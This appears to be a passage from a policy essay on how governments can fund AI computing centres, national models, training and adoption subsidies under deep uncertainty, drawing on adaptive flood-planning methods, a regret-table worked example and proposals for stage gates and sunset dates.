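The economic effects are slow as well. Jason Furman (November 2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent so far, or about 0.6 per cent with the accompanying rise in share prices. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The GDP figure mostly reflects construction, which adds to output whether or not the buildings prove useful, as it did in the fibre boom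 before that collapsed.

Industry 4.0's promoters argued that the gains would come later. That argument is more convincing for AI, because many people use it and its abilities are still growing. The earlier cases are therefore a better guide to how governments behave when they adopt a frame than to what AI will do.

### Chips do not wait like fibre

The fibre left over from the telecoms boom could sit unused for years and still serve later customers, because cables usually last 25 years or more. Technical progress also made the buried cables more useful.

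AI chips lose value as the technology improves. If performance per euro doubles every two and a half years, €100 million of chips bought in 2028 will do only as much work as €25 million of chips bought in 2033. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work, and eventually cost more to run than they earn. Large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over about five to six years in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years would be more realistic.

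Pessimists about how long AI chips stay valuable have a point but may overstate it. In 2025, companies were still renting out Nvidia chips from 2020. Old chips keep earning money when customers can't get enough new ones. A slump in demand would remove that protection just when a government would most want the chips it bought to hold their value.

Getting the timing wrong therefore costs more with AI than it did with fibre. If European demand for computing arrives in 2034 instead of 2029, the buildings, power connections and cooling systems would still be useful, though new chips might need more power and different cooling. Most of the original chips would be nearly worthless. The EU has left most of that loss with the owners, who would receive public payments until about 2033 if the first sites open in 2028. But Britain would bear the loss directly on the machines it bought.

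### What is a national model for?

Several governments also pay for, or are considering, AI models of their own, which they have to compare with models anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best model with freely available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

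Rivals can nearly erase a lead in AI in three months, while a gigafactory may take 18 months to open. A government that pays for a new general-purpose model to catch up with the frontier may therefore find, when it finishes, that a free one is better. This also weakens the race story, because such a short lead is worth less than the word "win" suggests.

Countries still have reasons to train a national model. Foreign developers may give local languages little attention. Officials may not trust Chinese weights with sensitive work, since nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. Companies that give weights away may start charging for them, or their governments may forbid the release. Engineers who have trained a model also know how to adapt and test other people's models, so a country may benefit from the training even if the model itself isn't useful.

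Raschka's figure is also limited because it comes from general benchmark scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, and the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. A country that relies on open weights would do well at most tasks but could be badly behind in the few that matter for its security.

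Computing power is more flexible than any single model, because a country can use it to run whichever model turns out best. The gigafactory rules allow this because they cover both training and running models. In that respect, the EU's purchase looks safer than a grant to one national champion.

### Too grand or too modest?

Critics of hype usually look for promises that are too large, and some promises about AI have been, but the current stories could also be too modest. When von der Leyen said in May 2025 that AI might approach human reasoning within a year, her sources were poor, and the scientists were right to object to them. Later events have still supported her forecast more than the objection. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why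 would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026).

That result matters for the argument about demand. If research groups and companies start running thousands of agents for days at a time, they will need far more computing power, and the worry about empty gigafactories will look misplaced. In that case Europe's plan is late and small. All seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents after expansion, while Elon Musk's company xAI already had around 200,000 chips of that kind or newer at one site in Memphis in 2025.

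Expecting too little of AI would also affect budgets outside computing. A government that expects AI to spread over decades can leave job losses and security to its ordinary retraining schemes and agencies. If the change takes five years, the government will need larger programmes before the unemployment figures show a problem. Income tax receipts could fall at the same time, and many countries rely heavily on taxing wages.

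The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Test scores and mathematical results fit the view that human-level AI will arrive soon, while Furman's figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Both can be right for a while, since a technology can improve quickly and spread slowly. An official who bases a ten-year budget on one of them is guessing how long adoption will lag behind improvement.

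## How can an AI strategy survive a wrong narrative?

A finance ministry has to fund AI while its advisers disagree about how much, and how soon, the technology will change the economy. It could look for spending that turns out tolerably well under several forecasts instead of commissioning a better forecast. People could then agree on what to do without agreeing on what will happen. Planners of rivers, flood defences and roads have worked this way for decades, because dams last longer than anyone can reliably predict rainfall.

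*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for decisions in which nobody can work out how likely each future is, goals conflict and results are unpredictable. Its example is the Colorado River, where a drought has been longer and more severe than expected. Public spending on AI fits this description because people who believe in a race with China and people who want European independence disagree about both their goals and how likely each future is.

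### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at RAND, an American research institute. In the early 1980s RAND was building detailed computer simulations of war. When a British fleet set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth. Lempert (2025) answers in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that a model can help people make better decisions even if it cannot improve their predictions.

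Participants first write down their goals, the possible plans and what they cannot predict. Analysts run each plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions the failures share. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

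In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River began a study of this kind. They tested the river's existing rules against 23,508 combinations of water flow, demand and reservoir operation. The states on the lower river were in trouble if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre with a foot of water.) The planners then tested packages of measures, such as desalination and water saving, that would begin when reservoirs or river flow fell below set levels. People could see which flows would do the damage without accepting a particular climate forecast.

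The method needs a model that links plans to results, and many agencies cannot afford to build one. Hydrologists know fairly well how a river fills a reservoir, but nobody has a tested model of how public computing power raises national income. A ministry can still ask under what conditions an AI plan fails, but it will probably have to answer with a spreadsheet and expert judgement.

### Adaptive pathways

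Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands start by asking how much change a measure can withstand before it stops meeting its goal, rather than by forecasting the change. They call that point an adaptation tipping point. If a dike works until the sea has risen by one metre, planners need climate scenarios only to estimate when that might happen. They then draw a diagram, similar to a metro map, of the measures that could take over at each tipping point, and decide which signals to watch.

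The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, has used this approach on the Thames since 2012. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the ten-year monitoring review in 2021 found that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated and that climate change was wearing out the defences faster. The agency then moved the deadline for upgrading the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London, from 2065 to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the deadline for deciding the Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The original plan had favoured two options, but their costs and benefits now looked much closer to those of the others, so the agency kept all the options open.

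The Thames plan survived being wrong about timing because it had scheduled reviews and options in reserve. The review brought spending forward, which is relevant to AI because progress may be faster or slower than officials expect. The Environment Agency also found that partners downstream needed 10 to 15 years to plan their upgrades, but it had allowed only five. A warning is useful only if it gives them enough time to plan. Monitoring has continued, and the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) records a 15-year review added in August 2026.

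Choosing a signal is difficult. Haasnoot told ClimateChangePost, a news site, that signals have to be timely, reliable and convincing to policymakers. Drought damage can be a misleading measure of climate change because it may have other causes. In AI, press coverage and the number of registered users have the same problem, because both can rise when a grant scheme opens.

### Real options

A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a fixed price, as the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Adaptive Investment Management* explains. A real option applies the same idea to physical projects. Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge opened to cars in 1966, but engineers had designed it so that it could carry a railway later, and trains began crossing it in 1999. The extra strength cost money upfront and would have been wasted if the railway had never come.

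MEDIATION's *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, from a European research project on climate adaptation, describe two ways in which options can change a decision. Sometimes it is better to wait for new information, even if a project looks worthwhile today. It can also make sense to build the first stage of a project that looks unprofitable, because this keeps open the choice to continue if conditions improve.

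Valuing an option properly requires knowing how likely each future is, and people disagree about that. Australia's official transport guidance, ATAP's *T8 Real options assessment*, lists the reliance on subjective probabilities among the method's limits. MEDIATION's *Real Options Analysis* finds that the method is widely used in energy research but has only a few practical examples in climate adaptation. The Dutch economist Zwaneveld, writing about bridges, dams and sluices, concludes that identifying the options for flexibility usually matters more than estimating their value. Even without calculating anything, a ministry can ask whether a data centre could start at a quarter of its planned size.

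### A worked example

A government can build all of a planned computing programme now, wait, or build it in stages. Demand for computing may boom, shift elsewhere (to foreign providers or to smaller machines in companies' own offices) or stall. The table gives illustrative net payoffs in billions of euros, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the difference between a choice's payoff and the best payoff possible in the same future.

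| Choice | Demand booms | Demand shifts elsewhere | Demand stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | +12 (0) | −4 (4) | −8 (8) | 8 |
| Wait | 0 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 12 |
| Build in stages | +8 (4) | −1 (1) | −2 (2) | 4 |

If demand booms, building everything now is the best choice and yields 12. A government that waited has a regret of 12, and one that built in stages has a regret of 4. If demand stalls, waiting is best, and a government that built everything has a regret of 8. Building in stages has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best choice in any single future.

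To add probabilities to that comparison, let *p* be the chance of a boom and suppose that the two bad futures are equally likely. Building everything now then yields 12*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, which is 18*p* − 6. Building in stages yields 8*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), or 9.5*p* − 1.5, and waiting yields nothing. Staging therefore has the best expected value when *p* is between 1.5/9.5 (about 16 per cent) and 4.5/8.5 (about 53 per cent). Below that range waiting is better, and above it building everything now is better.

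The two bad futures may not be equally likely, which changes the range in which staging is best. If every bad outcome is a stall, staging is best when the chance of a boom is between 20 and 60 per cent. If every bad outcome is a shift elsewhere, the range is 11 to 43 per cent. Two advisers who disagree completely about how a boom might fail should therefore both choose staging if they put the chance of a boom between 20 and 43 per cent. In this example, an adviser who is 70 per cent sure of a boom should build everything now.

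The weak point in the case for building in stages is the assumption that the government still earns 8 in a boom. A government that delays may lose that payoff because customers have signed with someone else or other buyers have taken the chips and grid connections. If the staged payoff in a boom falls from 8 to 3, staging is no longer the best choice at any probability of a boom. Waiting is better if the probability is below one in three, and building everything now is better if it is above. The case for staging therefore depends on how much delay reduces the payoff, and a ministry should put more effort into estimating that than into forecasting demand.

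Comparing options by their largest regret lets one extreme future reverse the ranking, even without evidence that it is likely. Suppose a promoter persuades the ministry to add a fourth future in which AI transforms the economy, building everything now yields 40, and staging yields 20. The largest regret from staging rises to 20, so building everything now, with a largest regret of 8, becomes the safest choice by this measure. When somebody adds an extreme future, the ministry again needs to estimate the odds, however roughly.

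### Turning the methods into clauses

A stage gate is a point at which a government releases further money only if a project meets conditions set in advance. The contract should state the measure, the threshold, who will measure it and what happens if the project passes or fails. It should also allow the project to speed up, as on the Thames. If the sponsor later changes the conditions, it should publish the old ones beside the new ones. That would have made India's revised project lists much easier to judge.

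A sunset date ends a programme unless the government decides to renew it. Payments have to stop on that date, whereas funding for nanotechnology continued after its authorisations lapsed. The plan also has to name who will take over any equipment that people still use.

The government needs to measure a baseline before it spends anything, so that a later study doesn't have to rely on records that happen to exist, as the E-rate study did. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), Britain's official guide to assessing public spending, tells officials to consider from the outset how they will evaluate a proposal and what resources the evaluation will need. Officials could go further and stagger a scheme so that some applicants start a year later and serve as a comparison group.

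The evaluators should not depend on the programme's promoters for their fee or their next contract. An audit office or a statistics agency can commission the study, and the government can commit in advance to publishing it by a fixed date. Complete independence is hard in AI because many people who understand the technology work for companies that sell it.

If a project is meant to earn income, its builder should sign paying customers before construction starts. A contract to pay for a fixed number of hours, used or not, puts the customer's own money at risk, whereas a letter of intent commits the customer to very little.

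Finally, a budget line should describe what the money pays for, such as shared computing for research, so that nobody gains by adopting a fashionable word. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future* (2026) gives an example of a label that is too broad. The European Commission announced more than €307 million for "AI and related technologies", and the calls for proposals covered two-dimensional materials (the family that includes graphene), navigation sensors and virtual worlds. These may all be good research, but the total is a poor measure of how much Europe spends on AI.

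### Computing centres

The EU's planned gigafactories, which depend on finding customers, are the largest test for these clauses. In October 2025, Julia Hess of the think tank interface and Felix Sieker of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung argued that the Commission had treated a shortage of computing as Europe's main problem and neglected demand. *Built for Purpose* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) proposes two ways to fill the sites. In the anchor-customer model, one or a few AI developers commit to most of the capacity, while in the multi-client model the site pools demand from many companies, start-ups and researchers with smaller needs.

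They doubt that the anchor model can work with European customers. They counted 36 AI models trained with very large amounts of computing by October 2025. American developers had made 28, and the only two European ones came from France's Mistral. Mistral had already announced a huge site of its own in France with a private provider, Fluidstack, so the gigafactories would be competing for the one obvious anchor customer. Even a gigafactory that won Mistral's business would depend on one company's success.

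Hess and Sieker therefore prefer the multi-client model, which is more robust because no single departure can empty the site. Its weakness is that demand is hard to estimate, as a rough calculation shows. Hess and Sieker describe small and moderate workloads as jobs that need up to a few dozen chips for hours or days. Suppose a typical customer uses 20 chips for three days a month, an average of two chips. A site with 25,000 chips would need 12,500 such customers to be full. If the same customers ran AI agents on their 20 chips around the clock, 1,250 would be enough. Companies' use of agents has grown since the two researchers wrote, but the tenfold gap shows that the number of interested firms is a poor guide to the right size of a site.

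Price is another difficulty, because specialised cloud companies that rent out AI chips are often cheaper. Several of them, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a public site cannot rely on being European to attract customers. Hess and Sieker suggest competing on services, such as ready-made software and help for beginners, and perhaps concentrating on one industry, such as car making in Germany. That advice is sensible, but helping beginners takes a lot of staff time and doesn't require 25,000 chips in one place. It is a better argument for a smaller opening phase than for the gigafactory.

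They also ask that every bid include an estimate of demand and evidence of customers' commitments, and the EU's rules now ask for such evidence. Officials could apply the same test again before a site expands. For example, they could release public money for expansion once unrelated customers have paid for 70 per cent of a site's commercial hours for six months, at prices that cover its running costs. The money would lapse if paid use stayed below 40 per cent for a year, and the site could expand ahead of schedule if customers were waiting for capacity. The EU's expansion money already depends on its next budget, but budget negotiations reflect agreement among governments rather than actual use by customers.

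Staging also works better if the slow parts come first. A project can secure its land, permits and grid connection early, for a small part of the total cost, and buy the chips last, because they lose value fastest. This reduces the government's loss from waiting, which was the weak point in the worked example.

Governments can also prepare for a change in the kind of computing that is in demand. *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that companies can train models at remote sites with cheap clean power, but that running the finished models works better close to users. It recommends remote access across a linked network, chips from several suppliers, and open software that runs on all of them, which would make it easier to adapt as demand changes. CEPS is less convincing when it urges Europe to bet on a different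 kind of AI, perhaps with smaller models or chips that imitate the brain. Some research on these is a good hedge, but moving most of the budget to them would make the strategy depend on another uncertain narrative.

### National models

A government that wants its own AI model can start by collecting text and speech in the national language, writing tests of how well a model handles local law and medicine, and building a small team of engineers, all of which would be useful with any model. It would next adapt the best model it can download. It would release money for training a new model from scratch only if the adapted model failed tests that officials had written beforehand.

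Adaptive pathways help here because the plan has an identifiable tipping point. Adapting free models works only as long as foreign companies keep releasing good ones. The warning signs are tighter licences, a longer gap between the best closed and open models, and new export restrictions. Before these signs appear, a country needs people who can train a model, because it could not hire them all in a month. Paying for a small team keeps that option open, much as the extra strength in the Lisbon bridge did.

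A national model should have an early sunset date, perhaps a year after release, because free models improve so quickly. The government should be able to switch to a free model without explaining why it is abandoning a symbol of national pride, which is harder if the national model has a patriotic name.

### Training and adoption subsidies

Training people is the safest of the five commitments, since those who understand statistics, computing and a profession such as medicine can use that knowledge whichever story about AI comes true. But some courses are still risky. A course in one company's product may be out of date in two years, and the value of a course in writing routine code depends on people continuing to write it. The gate should apply to the number of new places, not to students who have already started. Each year the government could compare what last year's graduates are doing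 with what similar people who didn't get a place are doing, then adjust the intake.

Subsidies for companies that adopt AI are the riskiest part of an AI strategy, because Italy's tax credits led firms to buy more machines with little gain in productivity. The EU's Apply AI Strategy, adopted in October 2025, aims to mobilise about €1 billion. The think tank Open Future points out that the strategy spreads the money across 11 priority sectors and recasts a network of more than 250 existing innovation hubs as "Experience Centres for AI". It would prefer to concentrate on two or three sectors. That would make the results easier to measure, but only some sectors will benefit from AI early and officials may not pick them, so starting modestly in several seems better than committing heavily to two.

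Awarding an AI subsidy by lottery among eligible firms would show what it achieves. Suppose officials offer €50,000 each to 1,000 firms chosen by lot, and 600 of them take the money and adopt an AI system, at a total cost of €30 million. If 450 of every 1,000 firms that lost the lottery also adopt one, the subsidy caused 150 adoptions, at €200,000 each. If 550 do, it caused only 50, at €600,000 each, and most of the money went to firms that would have adopted AI anyway. The government could publish a maximum cost per additional adoption in advance and close the scheme if the cost exceeds it. It should also record output per worker in both groups, because adoption is not itself the goal.

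### Public capacity to test AI

Britain and the United States have already tested, on a small scale, whether public capacity can outlast its label. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. A government of another party came to power in 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's standards agency, and in June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

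Both bodies kept testing AI models. The British institute still examines leading companies' models before release, and companies and researchers use Inspect, the free testing software it published in 2024. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. Governments need people who can measure what a model does, whether they are worried about accidents, spies or Chinese competition.

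The institutes' work changed along with their names. The British government said that its institute would no longer study bias or freedom of speech and would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The American institute's first director left in February 2025, and its later work gave more weight to national competition. The skills and equipment survived, but each government redirected them. Neither institute has existed for long, and interest in AI has risen throughout that time, so it is unknown whether a government would keep paying for its testers after interest fades.

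Testing capacity also supplies signals for the other four commitments. Officials who can measure models themselves can judge whether a free model is good enough to replace a national one, and they depend less on forecasts from companies with something to sell. Testing is useful if AI stalls, because the testers would be among the first to notice. To keep this capacity when enthusiasm for AI changes, a government could give it a permanent home and a budget line for testing advanced software, and pay its staff enough that companies don't hire them all away. A budget line doesn't solve another problem, which is that the British and American bodies still rely heavily on companies' willingness to give them early access.

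### Gaming, nervous builders and dull announcements

People can game stage gates. In Faridabad, a control room's automatic report listed broken cameras as working, and the operator of a computing centre could similarly report its own subsidiaries as customers. Good gates use measures that are hard to fake. Paid hours from unrelated customers are harder to invent than registered users, and auditors can check bank records and visit without warning. Two companies can still buy from each other to appear to have customers, and a determined minister can lower the threshold. Publishing the threshold doesn't prevent a minister from lowering it, but it lets outsiders see the change.

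Builders object that they cannot raise money for a twenty-year building on an eighteen-month commitment. Lenders will charge more if the public funder may withdraw, and some companies won't bid. The Dutch programme for flood protection and fresh water partly answers this objection. Kwakkel, a specialist in adaptive planning, notes that it combines yearly funding agreed in law with a commitment to short-term action and a list of long-term options. Builders there can rely on the money even though nobody has chosen the final project. An AI programme could guarantee full payment for each stage and pay a known fee if it stops at a gate.

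The fee makes staging less attractive, as the worked example shows. If the government pays builders €1 billion whenever it stops after a bad outcome, staging loses 2 when demand shifts elsewhere and 3 when it stalls. Its largest regret is still 4, the smallest of the three choices, but it has the best expected value only when the chance of a boom is between about 24 and 47 per cent, compared with 16 to 53 per cent before. Guaranteeing builders more makes staging less attractive still, and beyond some point the government might as well build everything or nothing.

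The political objection is the hardest to answer. Ministers win budgets with bold stories, and opponents can easily attack a plan that admits it may be wrong. There are counterexamples in flood protection. In 2012 Louisiana produced a 50-year, $50 billion plan for its coast after several earlier attempts had largely failed, and Groves reports in *Decision Support in a Changing and Contentious World* that it had broad support. Groves worked for RAND, which supported the planning, so he had reason to present it favorably. The state had also suffered the hurricanes of 2005, and voters who have lived through flooding need little persuading. No comparable event has made the public want a cautious AI plan.

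A minister can still announce the full sum, provided the announcement includes the conditions. "Up to €10 billion, as customers sign up" is less exciting than "€10 billion", but it does the minister less political damage if the customers don't come. The Thames plan has lasted through several changes of government, partly because moving one of its deadlines counts as a normal review, not a failure. People are more likely to accept changes to an AI programme as normal if its first review comes early and the government acts on the result, including when that means spending more.
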